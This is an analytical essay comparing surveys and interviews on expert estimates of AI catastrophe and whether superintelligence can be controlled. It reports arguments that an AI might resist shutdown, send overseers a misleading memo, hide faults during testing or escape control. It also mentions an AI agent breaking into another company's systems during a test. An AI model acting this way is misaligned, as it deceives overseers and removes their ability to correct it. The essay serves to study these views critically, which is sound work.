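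Someone who expects AGI only after 2050 could see almost no risk in the next decade and a great deal later. Uncertainty about the risk per decade also matters. If that risk is equally likely to be 20% or zero, the chance of catastrophe is 10% in the first decade but only 40% by 2100, because each decade without a catastrophe makes the zero rate more likely. Survey organisers can avoid these assumptions by asking for the probability of catastrophe by several dates.

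### Different events, different conditions

Some people use "doom" to mean that everyone dies, while others include any permanent loss of control. In *My views on “doom”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) distinguishes dying from having a bad future, and thinks there is a good chance that humanity survives but its future is bad. Adding "or similarly bad outcomes" to "human extinction" leaves the definition unclear. Benthall (2026), in the post *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad.

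No formula converts the probability of one of these events into that of another, but an event must be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. Both "extinction or disempowerment" and the death of at least a tenth of humanity include extinction. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of the world's population below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is for a much worse event in a shorter time, so the disagreement is larger than the gap between 5% and 10% suggests.

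Other figures are similar in size but refer to different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports a 10–20% estimate of p(doom) from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A chart in the same article shows specialists' estimate of a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030. Harm can be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival, so the second figure does not support the first.

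Conditions matter just as much. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker AI, the overall risk is:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI is built) × P(catastrophe, if AGI is built)

Two people can give the same overall risk of catastrophe from AGI while disagreeing about how likely AGI is and how likely it is to cause catastrophe if it arrives. A person who gives AGI a 50% chance, and catastrophe a 20% chance if AGI arrives, puts the overall risk at 10%. So does a person who is certain AGI will arrive but thinks it has only a 10% chance of causing catastrophe.

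Respondents also make different assumptions about what people will do to prevent a catastrophe. A commenter on *Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk* gave humanity a 7% chance of surviving the next hundred years, but 98% if AI research somehow stopped. Christiano's forecast was also conditional. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said in September 2026 that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it "without more robust alignment".

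When people decide whether to adopt a measure, the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it often matters more than the overall level of risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept that calculation, provided they agreed that a measure would reduce the risk by that amount.

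The summit's question covered every cause of catastrophe, so the guests' median for AI alone would be 25% or less. The published totals are not enough to calculate how much less. Removing this difference in scope would require asking both groups the same question.

### The argument over p(doom) in September 2026

Such estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger supported the post with his estimate. Axios observed that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while everyone else hears a warning of a risk they would never accept in an aircraft.

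Critics objected that the figure had no data behind it. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) argued that the public would take a percentage from Anthropic's head of alignment science as an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold thought researchers should warn people without giving numbers. Shendruk added that the speaker's reputation backs such a figure, and that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Hinton likewise told CNN that people who give these numbers are reporting a "gut feeling".

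More data may not help much. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones, which we can observe. But titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by today's AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, and would still reveal little about the future systems that people fear. Detailed calculations can also make estimates look more precise than they are. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* first combines probabilities for eleven claims to get about 37.5%, then judges that figure far too high and adjusts for possible biases to get 3.38%. A later estimate was 17.42%.

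Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike the term "p(doom)". Yudkowsky, who puts the risk above 95%, objects that the number should depend on what people do, and that people who give the same number may have "wildly different models" (quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*). In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) urges people trying to reduce the risk to drop the term, partly because it can refer to the next five years or the next two hundred.

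Defenders of numerical estimates reply that words are even less clear. Gold accepts that AI poses "serious risks", but a reader can't tell whether that means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. The word "substantial" in Michie's poll was just as vague. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for a number as a quick way to find out what to discuss with them. Someone at an AI company who answers 1% may need to hear the basic arguments, while someone who answers 80% may be ready to talk about what to do. One commenter on Yudkowsky's remarks adds that numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Verbal answers would have hidden the inconsistency between the general and control questions in the AI Impacts survey.

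A survey's percentages can accurately show what a group believes about this risk, even if the beliefs are poorly founded. Critics are right that nobody has measured the risk itself, and that a job title can make a guess seem more authoritative than it is. But a lack of data is no reason to assume that the risk is low, and people who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much caution is worthwhile.

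In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn proposes that experts keep giving numbers, but more of them. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with only three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. Someone judging by those sides might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. For AI, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. The probability is then C ÷ (C + N).

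An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance gets a probability of 25%. So does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, although that expert knows almost nothing either way. Lohn shows that two groups with probabilities of 0.1% and 25% could in principle see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. The extra questions would show whether this is the case, but Lohn concedes that the answers would still be attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Lohn also knew of no study that had tried the method on AI risk.

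## Whether superintelligence can be controlled: answers by background

A probability of catastrophe doesn't reveal whether the person who gave it thinks people could control a superintelligence. If the catastrophe would come from losing control, its probability is the product of three others:

P(catastrophe) = P(people build superintelligence) × P(they fail to control it, if they build it) × P(catastrophe, if they fail)

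Three imaginary respondents could all answer 5% for this century and still disagree completely about control:

| View | People build it | Control fails | Catastrophe follows | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is possible, but people may not achieve it | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Control is impossible, but superintelligence is very unlikely this century | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Control will fail, but the AI will probably treat people well | 50% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

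The second of the three probabilities also combines two questions, because people may fail to control a system they could have controlled. A company might know which precautions would work and skip them to save time. AI Impacts has asked researchers how important and how hard the alignment problem is, but their answers don't show whether they think people could stop a system that misbehaved.

### Field's survey of AI experts

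*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. The list also included about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. Everyone had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. The survey therefore compares technologists with one another and has no separate group of futurists, although safety researchers share many of the futurists' concerns.

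Field collected common objections to AI safety from interviews with AI experts and turned them into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Seven of the statements concern control, or whether the danger is worth worrying about:

| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
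|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
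| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's percentages by occupation match 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, or 86 of the total of 111. The safety researchers' averages almost certainly come from just seven people, because every average is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9 ÷ 7). None of the seven can have agreed that people can always turn AI off, because a single rating of 4 would have brought their total to at least 10 instead of 9.

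### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. In the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents with the first view generally wanted AGI sooner. Those with the second generally knew more about safety research and thought of future AIs as more like a species than like software.

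The two views differ over whether an advanced AI would have goals of its own. An off switch is enough to control a system without goals, but a system that plans towards a goal may try to stop people from using the switch. One respondent wrote that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly. Evidence about whether advanced systems pursue their own goals might therefore change more minds than improvements to the off switch.

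Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.64 points on a five-point scale on whether people can always turn future AIs off, but by only 0.36 points on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. Many academics therefore seem to expect such drives without concluding that turning the AIs off would fail. People in industry agreed more than academics that future AIs will be tools, but slightly less that people can always turn them off. Only 14 respondents worked in industry, so that difference could easily be chance.

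Respondents' answers differed much more by their hopes for AGI than by whether they were in academia or industry. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build it. Some may want AGI soon because they trust the switch, while for others the causation may be reversed.

The evidence for Field's conclusion that experts hold two distinct worldviews is fairly weak. The analysis shows which statements are correlated, but not whether respondents fall into two separate camps. The same statements would still be correlated if opinions were spread evenly from complete trust in control to none. Field also counts correlations as low as 0.25 as links between beliefs, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in answers.

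The off-switch statement is also an imperfect test of whether respondents think a superintelligence can be controlled. An engineer who thinks careful design could control one might still strongly disagree that people can "always just" turn AI off. Someone thinking about today's chatbots might agree with the statement but still expect a superintelligence to escape.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the abstract), and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% (77 + 43 − 100) thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. The statement about concern also doesn't mention loss of control, so a respondent who agreed with it could have had engineered viruses or cyberattacks in mind.

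### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This tendency is the main theoretical reason to doubt that an off switch would work.

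In Field's survey, 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, but the correct figure is at least 37%. Most of the experts still knew little or nothing about this concept, which is central to the argument that AI could escape human control.

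The less familiar people were with safety terms, the less concerned they tended to be. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost nonexistent. Four safety terms and nine statements also give 36 possible correlations, and about two would be statistically significant by chance if familiarity made no difference.

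Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising systems more capable than their overseers) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Safety researchers may account for part of this gap. Only about 26 people knew the term that well, and they probably included the seven safety researchers, none of whom agreed. If all seven were among the 26, about 4 of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. The gap between 21% and 41% is still large, but in groups of this size it could be chance. Field does not report whether the relationship holds without the safety researchers, which would be the most useful check.

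Even a strong correlation would not show that learning about safety makes people worry, since worried people have more reason to read about it, and a researcher's colleagues may influence both what they read and how much they worry. Field did test whether reading a short passage changes concern, by giving each participant one of four at random. Three warned about technology: an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *WIRED* news story about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to show that the passages had any effect.

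That experiment could easily have missed a small effect, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it. It also did not test the effect of months of study. But it does not support the hope that briefly explaining the arguments to sceptics would change their minds.

About half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Some of those who agreed had presumably met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves. AI Impacts likewise found some concern among researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines.

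The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could also reverse Field's argument and attribute their fear to not knowing how AI systems work. The correlations don't establish either claim. Field's data do show that the two sides know somewhat different things, which makes it harder for either to judge the other's arguments.

### The Pew and Elon canvassings

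The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University asked a much more varied group broader questions about human control. Their partnership produced 49 reports between 2004 and 2023, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). Two of these reports dealt directly with AI and human autonomy, though mostly with AI that people would use in daily life rather than superintelligence.

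Elon University's *Survey X* (2018) invited more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, and 979 responded to its question about AI. It asked whether by 2030 AI would most likely empower people and leave most of them better off, or reduce human autonomy so much that most would not be better off. Of those who responded, 63% expected most people to be better off and 37% did not.

The question combines control with welfare, so the 63% is not the share who expected people to stay in control. Two participants also held views that did not fit comfortably into the question's two options. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, expected AI both to enhance people's abilities and to diminish their autonomy. Katja Grace of AI Impacts put the chance that AI would leave everyone worse off below 50%, but thought the possible harm was so great that AI might still be bad for the world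 on balance.

*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports the later canvassing, which addressed control more directly. Its 540 respondents answered in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Asked whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives, 44% said yes and 56% said no. The 44% is not comparable with the 63% who were hopeful in 2018, because the questions differed and both canvassings relied on volunteers.

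A "no" to the later question does not mean that control is impossible. Stephen Downes, who works on digital technologies at the National Research Council of Canada, published his answer in a blog post also called *The Future of Human Agency* (Downes, 2023). He expected technology that lets people stay in control to exist by 2035, but thought it was "not at all clear that we will be using it". Many of those who answered "no" similarly argued that companies and governments have little incentive to give users more control, and that most users prefer convenience. Others thought the systems would be too complex for users to direct. Those who answered "yes" expected regulation and social norms to catch up, or companies to protect users' control in order to keep their customers.

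Most of these reasons concern the power AI gives some people over others. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University predicted that society would be asking "which humans are in control". On this view, a company could have perfect control over its AI systems while its users have almost none. Such answers are weak evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

### Developers and futurists in their own words

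Both canvassings recorded respondents' backgrounds, but neither published results by group. In 2018, 13% of those who described their main interest called themselves futurists or consultants, and 8% technology developers or administrators. In the later canvassing, the shares were 15% and 7%. The published comments include many respondents' occupations, so readers can compare individuals' reasons. But the organisers chose the comments to illustrate themes, so the selection doesn't show how common each reason was in either group.

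In 2018, several engineers and futurists gave almost identical reasons for concern. Eliot Lear, a principal engineer at Cisco, wrote that "technology outpaces our ability to understand its ramifications" and doubted that people would catch up by 2030. An anonymous "information-science futurist", also quoted by Elon University, feared that tools were "advancing more quickly than our ability to manage them wisely". Both attributed the problem to slow institutions, without suggesting that the machines would resist control.

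Both groups also worried about who would own the systems. Brian Behlendorf, a software developer who ran a blockchain project at the Linux Foundation, expected AI to increase the power of those who already had it, because personal data is expensive to acquire and AI applications would be harder to debug than ordinary software. The futurist Baratunde Thurston blamed the pursuit of profit and predicted that "we won't be more autonomous; we will be more automated". He wanted designers to ask people what they value, so he evidently thought a better outcome was possible.

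Both groups were divided internally about AI that might escape control altogether. Ramon López de Mántaras, who directed an AI research institute in Spain, opposed giving AI much autonomy because it would have "competence without comprehension". He thought AI should remain a tool or at most an assistant, with a human always involved. He worried that people would trust weak systems too much. Michael Dyer, a retired computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected general AI to become "an existential threat to humanity", though not before the second half of the century. He feared that decades of experience with harmless specialised systems would make people complacent.

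The futurist and existential-risk researcher Alexey Turchin thought there was a significant risk of trouble before 2030, possibly from human-level AI that was not aligned with human goals. Frank Feather, another futurist, expected AI to have only modest and positive effects by then if it was implemented carefully. He thought humans might become irrelevant or extinct later in the century as advanced humanoid successors replaced them. He seemed more accepting than alarmed, describing this as part of the "designed evolution of the species".

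Dyer and Turchin thus had more in common with each other than either had with López de Mántaras or Feather. In these examples, the developers and computer scientists referred more often to how software works, and the futurists to economic incentives and long-term change. But the examples are few, and there are exceptions. Paul Vixie, an engineer who helped design the internet's domain name system, wrote mainly about power, arguing that the less the public understands the economy, the easier it is for "powerful interests to practice control".

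### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners that asked directly about AI escaping human control. Most respondents were neither technologists nor futurists by trade. About 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and they included former senior officials and retired generals.

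The respondents came from outside AI research but were familiar with the debate about AI risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. As many as 85% worked professionally on AI risks and opportunities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

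The Future of Life Institute sponsored the survey and was a partner in it. The institute has published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and its head of AI and national security spoke at the launch event. The choice of respondents and questions could have raised the estimates, though nothing suggests that the sponsor changed any answers, and the think tank says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

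The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. Many answers lay towards one end or the other, so the median does not show how deeply respondents disagreed.

The Institute for Security and Technology has twice described this result incorrectly. Its web page, *AI and the Future of National Security*, says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. At the launch, one of the report's authors said that respondents were "very confident" it would happen (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), but someone who gives a 33% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

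Respondents gave much lower probabilities of disaster. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40% gave at least 5%. Most put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. A person who gave a 33% chance of losing control within ten years and a 5% chance of the catastrophe by 2050 would have to think that losing control would lead to such a catastrophe by then at most 15% of the time (5 ÷ 33). The published figures don't show how many people gave this combination of answers, but the typical respondent evidently considered a loss of control much more likely than mass death.

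The meaning of these answers depends heavily on how respondents understood losing control. The report refers to AI operating "outside human control", while the web page adds "with no way to regain it". If respondents imagined a permanent loss, most of them apparently thought humanity could survive it. If they also counted temporary failures, 33% may even be low. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

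When respondents chose the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 39% included people slowly handing over their agency to AI systems, compared with 72% who included misuse by adversaries. One respondent worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about the human skills that would be lost. This gradual process is closer to the concerns in the Pew and Elon canvassings than to a machine that defeats its off switch.

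The survey also included a question on how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and the limit, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The report's foreword describes this group as a majority of respondents, but it was about 34 of the 111. Many of the others felt unable to name a limit.

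Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI and 39% were sceptical, with only 5% very confident. Those who answered the cybersecurity section also considered whether operators could regain control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits. None was highly confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The most common answer, from 48%, was that it would depend entirely on how the system was built.

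## What interviews add to survey numbers

In Field's 2025 survey, many academics seemed to expect advanced AIs to have self-preservation drives without concluding that an off switch would fail. The answers could not show why. An interviewer can ask, and may learn that a respondent trusts engineers to design around the drive, was thinking of today's chatbots, or had never connected the two ideas.

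### How an interview study works

Interviewers usually start by writing to people whose work they know, then ask each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) did both for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, inviting 182 researchers, of whom 25 agreed to talk. Seven came from searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight from conference workshops, and ten from recommendations and professional contacts. People who publish on an intelligence explosion have probably thought about it more than their colleagues, whether they fear it or dismiss it. Snowball sampling can also keep a study within one social circle, so the interviewers asked for names of people who might disagree.

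In a semi-structured interview, everyone gets the same core questions, and the interviewer improvises the follow-ups. The questions can lead people towards an answer. Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves beyond human understanding within a year, and described it to those who hadn't. They later asked how worried people were about automated AI research, when everyone already had a vivid example in mind. With improvised follow-ups, a view may also be missing from a transcript only because the interviewer never asked about it.

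Transcription software can get technical terms wrong or drop a "not", and a transcript doesn't capture the speaker's tone. Researchers then remove names and other identifying details, which protects interviewees but hides useful context. All seven current employees of leading AI companies in the study appear only as "Research Scientist", so readers can't tell which of them work on safety.

Next, someone reads the transcripts, labels passages by what they express, and groups the labels into themes. This is called coding, and it depends on judgement. A second coder can label the same transcripts independently to show how much the results depend on who did it. Simply counting how often the two agree is misleading, because coders who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

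κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each classify 20 of 25 interviewees as seriously worried, and they agree on 21 of the 25. Their observed agreement is 84%, but chance alone would produce 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is only moderate.

Field and colleagues could not report a kappa because Severin Field developed the themes alone. For the charts, they had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each person's position. Their published example prompt includes the type of organisation the interviewee works for. A coder who knows this may interpret an ambiguous remark differently if it comes from a company researcher rather than a professor, which could exaggerate the difference between the groups.

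Whoever writes up the interviews chooses a few sentences from many hours of conversation, and may favour remarks that are striking or that support a view they already hold. Readers can check the selection only if they can see the transcripts. Field and colleagues promised interviewees that they would delete their transcripts when the research was finished. In an earlier study by Vael Gates, 83 of 97 interviewees agreed to share anonymised transcripts.

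### Gates's interviews, 2022

Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video for 40 to 60 minutes in February and early March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Gates found 92 of them through lists of papers at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences and the other five through recommendations. In a talk that June, Gates (2022) said the first e-mail to researchers had not mentioned risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who were already worried. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and Gates thought the war might have made some interviewees more concerned about existential risk.

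Gates presented the researchers with two arguments that humans could lose control of AI, using the example of an AI that runs a company. The owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to express such wishes fully in mathematics. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

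In the example, the AI's plans keep failing because people shut it down. If it needs their approval, it can send them a one-page memo that leaves out important information. The shutdown argument, an application of instrumental convergence, is that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, and that this is dangerous.

| Argument | People who responded | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
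|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) |
| Shutdown | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because at least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid during the conversation, and at least 15 did the same with the shutdown argument. Gates's team counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting an argument, so a majority accepted each one. Counting only people who never said "invalid" would reduce acceptance to at most 39% for alignment and 44% for shutdown. Some people probably changed their minds as they talked. Others may have accepted only part of an argument, agreeing that systems will not do exactly what their designers intended but denying that this is dangerous.

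The interviewees' objections to the alignment argument included:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Designers will not give an AI a goal that causes such trouble.
- Humans also fail to share each other's goals, and society copes.
- AI does not need to be perfectly aligned to be safe.

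Interviewees most often replied to the shutdown argument by saying that designers would avoid goals that give an AI an incentive to resist shutdown, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise the AI and stop it. Most of these objections assume that people will find faults and fix them, as they do in ordinary engineering. That assumption is reasonable for most technologies, but it might fail if an AI resists correction, because such a system could also hide its faults during testing. An objector needs to explain why the incentive would not arise, or why supervisors would notice it in time.

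Seventeen interviewees also volunteered that they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. The true numbers may be higher because Gates did not ask everyone to make the comparison.

#### Did the interviews change the opinions they recorded?

Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment before the interview. Thirty of those who hadn't still accepted the alignment argument at some point, but they had just heard it from Gates, who found it worrying. Gates also introduced the question about when AGI would arrive by describing ten years of rapid progress and the money and talent flowing into AI. Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AGI would arrive, 30 said that it never would, and 9 said both.

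In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) recommended 11 of the transcripts to anyone who wanted to do "outreach" to researchers. Gates compared the interviewer's role to a therapist's, because a good relationship makes people more open to discussion however persuasive the arguments are. Five or six months later, Gates's team asked 86 interviewees whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said yes, and 12 (15%) had done something new in their work as a result. An hour's conversation may influence people more than the short reading passages in Field's survey, which had no clear effect. But the follow-up question did not measure whether people had become more or less worried, and those who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it.

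The coding was also fairly loose. One person did most of it, and Gates helped and corrected some labels but did not check them all. Gates sometimes skipped questions that might frustrate sceptics, such as whether they would consider working on alignment. The results are therefore best read as researchers' reactions to a sympathetic presentation of the arguments, rather than as a survey of what they already believe or what worries them without prompting.

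### Company and university researchers on automated AI research

Field and colleagues conducted their 25 interviews in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

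Their main reason, given by 18 of them, was that faster AI research would make other dangers arrive sooner. Seventeen feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Only six mentioned the concentration of power in whichever company or country automated its research first, and another six mentioned researchers losing their jobs or their relevance.

The interviewers sought out people who work on this subject and discussed it with them for most of an hour, so the figure of 20 out of 25 shouldn't be generalized to all AI researchers. In the UCL survey, where researchers named their greatest worry in their own words, far fewer mentioned loss of control of any kind. The interviews are more useful for showing how people combine opinions. Sixteen interviewees doubted that AI progress would become explosive, and at least 11 of them (20 + 16 − 25) still considered automated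 research one of the most serious risks. Someone can worry that research will move too fast for regulators without expecting explosive progress.

#### The divide between companies and universities

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), 12 of the 21 interviewees with a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Company researchers mostly thought AI could take over AI research through steady improvements to existing methods, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

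All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI, and one praised company leaders for raising the risks themselves. Academics reported less discussion and more scepticism. One doctoral student said that a researcher who brought up an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

But the groups' views overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden leap. At least four of the nine academics named automated research as a leading risk, since only five people in total did not. The evidence therefore seems stronger for a difference in workplace culture than for a difference in concern.

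Interviewees suggested three reasons for the divide. People who believe in rapid progress choose to work at AI companies, employees see that progress firsthand, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate it to investors. All three could be true, and 25 interviews cannot show how much each contributes.

Some summaries of the study also claim more than its counts support. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly for internal use, but the results section counts 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer, with six more saying that it would depend. Field's later article says the interviewees do not disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, although the study found that two clearly dismissed it. The article also uses the interviews to argue for public hearings and government monitoring of AI research.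 Those proposals may be sensible, but given these discrepancies, it helps to have transcripts that others can check.

### Safety experts who doubt the standard story

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024. All the interviewees at least partly accepted that AI poses an existential risk, so the study shows how people concerned about that risk disagree about its causes.

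McLean asked 17 people how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a system with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean did not discuss every view with everyone, so the true share who accepted the story could be anywhere from 41% (7 of 17) to 88% (15 of 17), depending on what the other eight thought.

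Alex Turner, one of the two who objected, argued that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies" that always misread what people ask for. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for it. Gillian Hadfield feared that companies would build AI into banking and law before it could reliably follow society's rules, and that people would then lose trust in those institutions and the economy would collapse.

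Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. If the two don't overlap, they add up to 6%, close to the median AI researcher's 5% in the AI Impacts survey. On a questionnaire, 6% and 5% would look like almost the same answer. But most of Belrose's 6% concerns who owns AI, so Belrose favoured making powerful AI systems openly available. Someone whose 5% came entirely from AI escaping control might want to restrict access to those systems.

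Four of McLean's 17 interviewees thought a very rapid transition to superintelligence was likely, and one thought it was unlikely. Three described the point at which AI can do AI research as a critical threshold. One of those three was David Krueger, who later co-authored the study in which 20 of 25 people named automated research as a leading risk. The difference between three and 20 is weak evidence that experts had become more worried, because McLean's questions did not focus on automated research.

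McLean describes the study as a personal interpretation, not a scientific analysis. The questions changed over the year, and one chart includes predictions that McLean inferred from "the vibe of the conversation". Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. McLean often had to press people for a concrete story of how things might go wrong, which could make their fears seem more definite than they were. The interviews left McLean less concerned about the standard takeover story and more concerned about inequality and failing institutions. Field, by contrast, found the case for concern about self-improving AI harder to dismiss after the interviews, which suggests that an interviewer's conclusions depend on whom they talk to and what they ask.

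### A developer and a critic on the same podcast

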